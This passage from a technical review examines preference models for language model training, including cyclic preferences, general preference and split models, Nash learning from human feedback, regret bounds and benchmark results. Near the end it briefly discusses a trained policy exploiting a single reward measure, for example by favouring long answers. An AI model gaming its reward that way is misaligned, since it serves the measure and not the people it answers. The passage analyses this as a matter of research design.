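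Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that the probabilities of all rankings of three items determine every average and correlation, except for a shift and a change of scale that don't affect choices. These probabilities can be computed from best-of-three and pairwise choices. For example, the probability of the ranking i, j, k is the probability that j beats k minus the probability that j is the best of the three. For n items, the required number of three-way rankings grows roughly as n², and no method can do much better, since every pair must appear in enough of them. The bound on this number also grows as 1/p²⁴, where p is the probability of the rarest ranking, so it is useless for planning a study.

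In one simulation with equal averages and strong correlations, the researchers gave the model a person's ranking of four items and asked it to predict that person's choice between two others. Training on three-way choices gave 79% accuracy, while training on pairs gave 50%, no better than guessing. The benefit was much smaller on real ratings of films, jokes and sushi. On one set of Netflix ratings, three-way training raised the correlated model's accuracy from 56% to 61%, but a model with one score per film and no correlations also reached 61%.

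Correlations can matter more when choosing a set of options. For a menu of two kinds of sushi, the model without correlations picked two kinds of tuna, which appeal to many of the same people. The model with correlations picked tuna and sea urchin, which divides opinion but appeals to people who like tuna less.

This model can represent disagreement between people but not cycles. An item with a higher average score always wins more than half its comparisons with a lower-scoring item, so the majority choices follow a single order. A ranking of three items cannot record a cycle either, because the rater must put them in order. Detecting a cycle requires pairwise choices as well, which Butler and Pogrebna collected in their lottery experiment.

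## Preference models that allow cycles in language model training

A reward model gives each response one score, so it must contradict part of any cycle in its training data. Preference models that don't assign a single score can represent the cycle, but if every response loses to some other response, there is no best one for training to aim for. Training usually aims instead for a mixture of responses that no other policy beats more than half the time. These preference models learn artificial cycles perfectly, but on ordinary benchmarks their advantage over Bradley–Terry reward models is small or inconsistent. The largest gain in training probably has little to do with cycles.

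### One vector per response

The most direct way to allow cycles is to train a network that reads two responses together and predicts which one people prefer. Comparing every pair among 100 responses then takes 4,950 runs of the network, and the prediction can depend on which response comes first. The general preference model in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) avoids both problems. It reads each response separately, as a reward model does, but gives it a vector instead of a score.

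The vector's 2k entries give the response one point in each of k planes. The model compares response i with response j in three steps.

1. Rotate each of i's points a quarter turn anticlockwise, which changes (x, y) to (−y, x).
2. Multiply the result by j's vector, entry by entry, and add up the products.
3. Treat the sum as log-odds and convert it into a probability with the logistic function.

In the running example, A's point (0, 1) becomes (−1, 0), and its dot product with B's point (−3, 0) is 3, as required. The formula is the low-rank one described earlier, so swapping the responses always flips the sign. Here, however, a language model computes the points from the text, so it can compare responses that nobody has judged. For 100 responses, the language model runs 100 times, and each comparison after that needs only a few multiplications. A separate component uses the prompt to set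 each plane's weight.

Zhang and colleagues scale every vector to length one to keep training stable, which limits what a single plane can represent. Three points on a circle can form a cycle only if the three log-odds are proportional to the sides of a triangle. No triangle has sides of 3, 6 and 1, so one plane cannot reproduce the running example. Two planes can reproduce it, because the second can hold the rest of each vector's length without affecting the log-odds.

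### Artificial cycles and ordinary benchmarks

To test the general preference model on cycles, Zhang and colleagues built four datasets from UltraFeedback, whose responses have separate ratings for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They trained this model and a Bradley–Terry model from Gemma 2B, a small language model. The general preference model predicted every test comparison correctly, while the Bradley–Terry model's accuracy ranged from 50.0% to 62.9%. A model with one score per response can agree with at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle, so its accuracy cannot exceed 66.7%. The Bradley–Terry model came close to this limit on three of the datasets. Because the researchers constructed the cycles, the results are evidence of what the model can learn, not of what people prefer.

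They then trained both models on about 80,000 ordinary comparisons and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. With Gemma 2B, the general preference model averaged up to 82.3%, compared with 74.9% for Bradley–Terry. With the larger Llama 3.1 8B, the scores were closer, at 91.9% and 90.6%. Each RewardBench question pairs a better response with a worse one, and two responses cannot form a cycle. The gains must therefore come from something else, such as the greater flexibility of vectors or the limit on their length.

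### Separating the score from the cycle

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any fixed number of planes, some cycle is so complex that the model cannot also represent a response that beats every member. The paper therefore gives each response a score as well as a vector, and adds the difference between two responses' scores to the log-odds from their vectors. This is the blade-chest formula, with a language model producing the scores and vectors. Because the vectors have length one, their contribution to the log-odds is limited, so a response with a high enough score beats every member of any cycle.

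Huang and colleagues tested this on artificial data in which one response beat three others that formed a cycle. Both their split model and the general preference model with two planes first learned which response was best, which raised accuracy from about 50% to 75%, and then learned the cycle. The split model finished the first stage sooner and ended with higher accuracy. A general preference model with one plane never learned the cycle.

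The parts labelled transitive and cyclic are not fully separate. A truly cyclic part gives no response an overall advantage, which requires the vectors to average to zero. In one trained model, their average was (0.13, −0.51), whose length is more than half the maximum possible. The "cyclic" part therefore contained some of the ranking, so its size does not measure how cyclic the preferences are. The least squares method described earlier would separate the two parts properly for a given set of responses.

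The next table gives average accuracy in percent. The ranges cover vectors of different lengths. RewardBench 2 is a harder successor to RewardBench in which the model must pick the best of four responses.

| Benchmark and starting model | Bradley–Terry | General preference model | Split model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, Gemma 2B | 74.9 | 80.3–82.3 | – |
| RewardBench, Llama 3.1 8B | 90.6 | 91.4–91.9 | – |
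| RewardBench 2, Gemma 2B | 55.9 | 55.3–56.4 | 57.1–57.6 |
| RewardBench 2, Llama 3.1 8B | 70.1 | 69.7–70.1 | 70.7–71.0 |

On RewardBench 2, the general preference model has almost no advantage left. The split model does best with both starting models, but with Llama it leads Bradley–Terry by at most 0.85 points. Removing minor components of the split model, such as the fixed vector length, changed its average by between −0.97 and +0.58 points, so design details could easily explain a lead of this size. Huang and colleagues emphasise the questions with several correct answers, where the split model scored 74.51% and Bradley–Terry 73.53%. All scores in this category are multiples of 1/102, so the two models differ by one question.

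### What to aim for when no response is best

If the cycle in the running example is what people really want, a chatbot that always gives A is a poor choice, because people would prefer C 73% of the time. Always giving B or C is even worse. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Munos, Valko and colleagues brought an approach from game theory to language model training. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Wang and colleagues had already considered the same objective for preference learning in general.

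A policy π gives each possible response a probability. Munos and colleagues look for the policy with the best result against its strongest opponent:

maximise over π the minimum over π′ of P(π beats π′).

Both sides can choose from the same policies, so neither has an advantage, and the value of the game is one half. There is therefore always a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. When both sides use this policy, they are at a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can do better by changing its own policy.

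For a three-item cycle, the solution is easy to compute. Let a, b and c be the shares of A, B and C in the mixture. Each item must win exactly half its comparisons with the mixture. A's probability of beating B is 0.453 above one half, and C's probability of beating A is 0.231 above one half, so for A the condition is

0.453 b = 0.231 c.

The other two conditions have the same form. Together, the conditions make each item's share proportional to the margin over one half in the comparison between the other two items. These margins are 0.498 for A's share, 0.231 for B's and 0.453 for C's. Dividing each by their sum gives shares of 42% for A, 20% for B and 38% for C.

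The mixture depends only on the comparison probabilities, so it stays the same if people compare A and C ten times as often as the other pairs. The Bradley–Terry order reverses in that case. In practice, a preference model trained on limited data is still more accurate for the kinds of pairs that appear often in that data.

Munos and colleagues also show that the mixture changes smoothly with the population. In their example, one group prefers the second of three responses to the first, another prefers the first to the third, and another prefers the third to the second. Each group is indifferent about the other pairs. If the groups make up 32%, 34% and 34% of the population, the Nash policy gives the first, second and third responses 34%, 34% and 32% of the time, respectively. A policy that maximises a Bradley–Terry reward always gives the first response. If the first group grows to slightly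 more than a third and the other two stay equal, the Bradley–Terry policy always gives the second response instead, while the Nash policy's percentages barely change.

### When the mixture misleads

If the cycle is a distortion, however, the Nash mixture can give more weight to worse options. In the shoe example, B has the highest full-feature score at 6.5, followed by A at 6.0 and C at 2.5. But B gets the smallest share of the mixture, and C gets almost twice as much.

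Under the method designed for cycles, a shoe drawn from the mixture has an average score of 4.76, which is worse than the 5.0 expected from picking one of the three at random. The Bradley–Terry reward model ignores the cycle and, when fitted with equal counts, would always pick A, for a score of 6.0. The comparison probabilities alone are not enough to determine which policy to use.

Even when a cycle is real, the guarantee applies to the mixture and not to any single answer. A person with these preferences who receives A would still usually choose C over A.

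### Finding the mixture

Simple training methods tend to follow the cycle. In the running example, a policy that mostly gives A learns to give C, then B, then A again. The average of all past policies can still approach the equilibrium, but storing many versions of a large language model takes a lot of space. Munos and colleagues developed Nash-MD, a method whose latest policy converges without this averaging. It repeats three steps.

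1. Combine the current policy with the starting policy by multiplying powers of their probabilities, which pulls the current policy part of the way back.
2. Calculate each response's probability of beating a response from this combined policy.
3. Increase the combined policy's probability of the responses that win more often, and use the result as the new current policy.

The pull towards the starting policy damps the circling. It also changes the target to the equilibrium of a game that penalises moving away from that policy. The distance to this equilibrium, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is at most a constant divided by the number of steps.

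Munos and colleagues tested a neural-network version of Nash-MD on text summaries, with the language model PaLM 2 as the judge. The best of six Nash-MD models beat a model trained with an ordinary reward 59.8% of the time. The worst, which used the strongest pull towards the starting policy, won 28.4% of the time. The researchers say the experiment does not show that either approach is better, because Nash-MD relied on a preference model and the other approach on a reward model, and the two may have differed in quality.

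The mixture also depends on the choice of payoff. Zhang and colleagues propose a training method that maximises average log-odds instead of the probability of winning. With log-odds as payoffs, each item's share in the running example is proportional to the log-odds between the other two, so the mixture becomes 60% A, 10% B and 30% C. People would choose C over a response from this mixture 59% of the time, so the mixture is no longer unbeaten in the sense Munos and colleagues intended. Using log-odds also gives more influence to near-certain preferences, whose log-odds are the hardest to estimate.

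### How many comparisons it takes

In *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026) study how quickly a system can learn the equilibrium while it collects comparisons. They assume that the log-odds are bilinear in known features of the two responses, with a low-rank matrix of unknown weights. In each round, the system receives a prompt, produces two responses and learns which one a person prefers. Its regret is the total amount, summed over all rounds, by which its main policy's win probability against the strongest opponent falls below one half. As in Nash-MD, a penalty (the regulariser) keeps the policies from becoming extreme.

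Their central result bounds this shortfall by a constant times the square of the error in the estimated weights, so halving the error cuts the bound to a quarter. An error in the weights changes the chosen policy, but near the equilibrium of a game with a curved penalty, a small change in policy increases the shortfall very little.

They analyse two algorithms. The bounds below omit constants and some logarithmic factors. T is the number of rounds, d is the number of features, 2r is the rank of the table, and η is larger when the penalty is weaker. C measures how well the exploratory responses cover the features, and is at most 1/d.

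| Algorithm | Bound on the regret |
|---|---|
| Greedy: play the equilibrium of the current estimate against an exploratory policy, and update after every round | The smaller of η d⁴ (log T)² / C and d² √T / √C |
| Explore first: collect exploratory comparisons, then fix the policy | √(η r T) / C² or r^(1/3) T^(2/3) / C^(4/3), depending on how long it explores |

The baseline is an earlier bound for the greedy algorithm, which grows as e^(9η) (log T)². The factor e^(9η) is about 8,100 when η is 1 and 66 million when η is 2, whereas the new bound grows only in proportion to η. The new bound also covers any strongly convex penalty, while the earlier one holds only for a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence. However, Lee and colleagues have to assume that the exploratory responses cover every direction in feature space, an assumption the earlier analysis did not make.

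These results describe how regret grows but are no use for planning a dataset. With 100 features, the bounds are uninformative until at least ten billion comparisons have been made, even ignoring constants. The regret also counts only the main policy and leaves out the exploratory responses that people must read and judge.

### Cycles among many responses

People can compare many more than three responses to a prompt, and each additional response creates more chances for a cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) calculates how likely cycles become when every labeller has a consistent order. Three responses can be ranked in six orders. If all ways of dividing a population among these orders are equally likely, the chance of a cycle is about 6%.

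For larger numbers of responses, Liu and colleagues assume that each labeller ranks them at random. Each response has a positive weight, and the labeller picks a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then a second choice from the rest in the same way, and so on. If at least three labellers vote on each pair and the weights stay within fixed limits, the probability of a cycle approaches one exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. When a cycle exists, no reward model can match all the majority choices.

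The theorem is a weaker argument against reward models than it appears, because its cycles come from asking a limited number of people. Under the assumed random orders, the comparison probabilities follow the Bradley–Terry model, with the weights as strengths. With enough labellers, the majority would therefore prefer the response with the higher weight in each pair, and the cycles would disappear unless some weights were equal. More responses require more labellers, because more of the responses have nearly equal weights. Lasting disagreement between groups, as in Condorcet's paradox, would produce cycles that no number of labellers could remove, but the theorem does not show how common such disagreement is.

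A cycle also does not always affect the policy. If three poor responses form a cycle and a fourth beats them all, the fourth is still the obvious choice. Liu and colleagues prove that, when there are no ties, the Nash policy gives a single response if and only if that response beats every other one more than half the time. Otherwise it mixes at least three responses. It only uses responses from the top group, the smallest set whose members all beat everything outside it, though it may not use all of them.

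In the same random model, a single winner becomes rare as the number of responses n grows. Ignoring logarithmic factors, its probability falls as 1/√n with three labellers, as n^(−2/3) with five, and almost as 1/n with a large odd number. With three labellers, going from 10 responses to 1,000 makes a single winner about ten times less likely. The rate depends on the limits on the weights, which prevent any response from being overwhelmingly better than the others.

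Liu and colleagues see the mixture as a way to preserve minority preferences, since a policy that fully maximises a reward gives only one response. But the mixture does not give each response in proportion to how many people favour it. If one response beats every other 51% of the time, the Nash policy always gives that response, and the other 49% of choices have no influence.

### Training language models with these preferences

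Zhang and colleagues directly compared general preference models with Bradley–Terry models as guides for further training. They trained Llama 3 8B with two training methods, two sizes of preference model and three rounds of training, which makes 12 comparisons. They measured success on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 Turbo chooses between the trained model's response and a reference response. The general preference model led to a higher win rate in all 12 comparisons. After a correction for the judge's bias toward long responses, Bradley–Terry did better in 10 of them, so much of the general model's apparent advantage came from length. In the most extreme case, the model trained with general preferences wrote responses that averaged 3,249 tokens, compared with 1,969 for Bradley–Terry.

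Huang and colleagues got better results by changing the weights of the two parts of their split model during training. In round t, they multiply the score part by 1 + 1/√t and the cyclic part by 1 − 1/√t. With preferences from the Gemma 2B model, this reached a length-corrected win rate of 44.75% on AlpacaEval 2.0, 1.75 points higher than the same model with fixed weights. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, its win rate was 46.8%, compared with 40.9% for Bradley–Terry and 42.1% for the general preference model. When they trained the larger Gemma 2 9B, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 52.2%, compared with 48.8% for Bradley–Terry.

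This schedule ignores the cyclic part in the first round. By the third round, it gives the cyclic part a weight of 0.42 and the score part a weight of 1.58. The best results therefore came from a method that gave cycles less weight than the fitted preferences did, so they are weak evidence that modelling cycles caused the gain. Applying a similar schedule to an ordinary reward model would show how much of the gain comes from the larger scores alone.

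The largest reported gain comes from *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026). The method samples eight responses to each prompt and compares them in the three planes of a general preference model. Within each plane, it averages each response's results against the other seven and rescales the averages so that all planes vary equally. It then adds up each response's rescaled averages, using plane weights that depend on the prompt, and trains the model to make responses with high totals more likely. If one plane begins to account for too much of the variation, a monitor reduces its weight. The baseline was the same kind of reinforcement learning with a Bradley–Terry reward, and both started from Llama 3 8B.

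| Benchmark | Bradley–Terry reward | Umer and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-corrected win rate | 41.9% | 56.5% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, uncorrected win rate | 40.5% | 48.3% |
| Arena-Hard v2, win rate | 0.8% | 1.3% |
| MT-Bench, score | 7.69 | 8.33 |
| WildBench, score | 35.4 | 38.0 |

The new method's responses were shorter, at 1,600 tokens against 1,893, so length does not explain this gain. Cycles probably don't explain it either. A single plane can already represent a cycle, but with only one plane the length-corrected win rate was 44.2%, so 12.3 of the 14.6 points came from using three planes. Averaging over the group also cancels much of a cycle. If A, B and C are the only responses in a group, the averages give the same order as least squares.

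A more likely explanation is that several separately scaled measures of quality are harder to exploit than one. For example, a policy that improves only on the measure that favours long answers gains little if it gets worse on the others. When Umer and colleagues rescaled all the planes together instead of separately, the win rate fell by about 4 points and responses grew to 2,104 tokens. Several Bradley–Terry rewards, each scaled separately, might be as hard to exploit without allowing cycles.

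### Whether an ordinary reward does as well

The standard approach is still to define preferences as complete and transitive and represent them with a reward, as the tutorial *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, October 2026) does. One defence of this practice is that a transitive reward trained on carefully checked data works just as well.

The direct comparisons partly support this. On RewardBench 2, Bradley–Terry matched the general preference model when both started from Llama 3.1 8B and trained on the same curated comparisons. It also usually led to better policies after the correction for length. Better data seems to matter more than the form of the model. *Skywork-Reward-V2* trained ordinary reward models on the cleaned data described earlier, and these improved on older open models by far more than the split model's lead of less than 2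 points over Bradley–Terry, though the benchmarks differed.

But these benchmarks cannot measure the harm from ignoring real cycles. They mostly test whether a model picks a response that someone has already marked as correct or better, and filtering with a reward model removes cyclic labels before training. Win rates from AI judges are similarly limited because they compare each trained model with a fixed reference, not with every alternative people might prefer. All the trained policies here also started from models released in 2024 with at most 9 billion parameters, so the differences may not carry over to current systems. A fairer test would collect several responses to each prompt, have the same people judge every pair more than once, and then ask them to choose between the policies trained with each kind of model.
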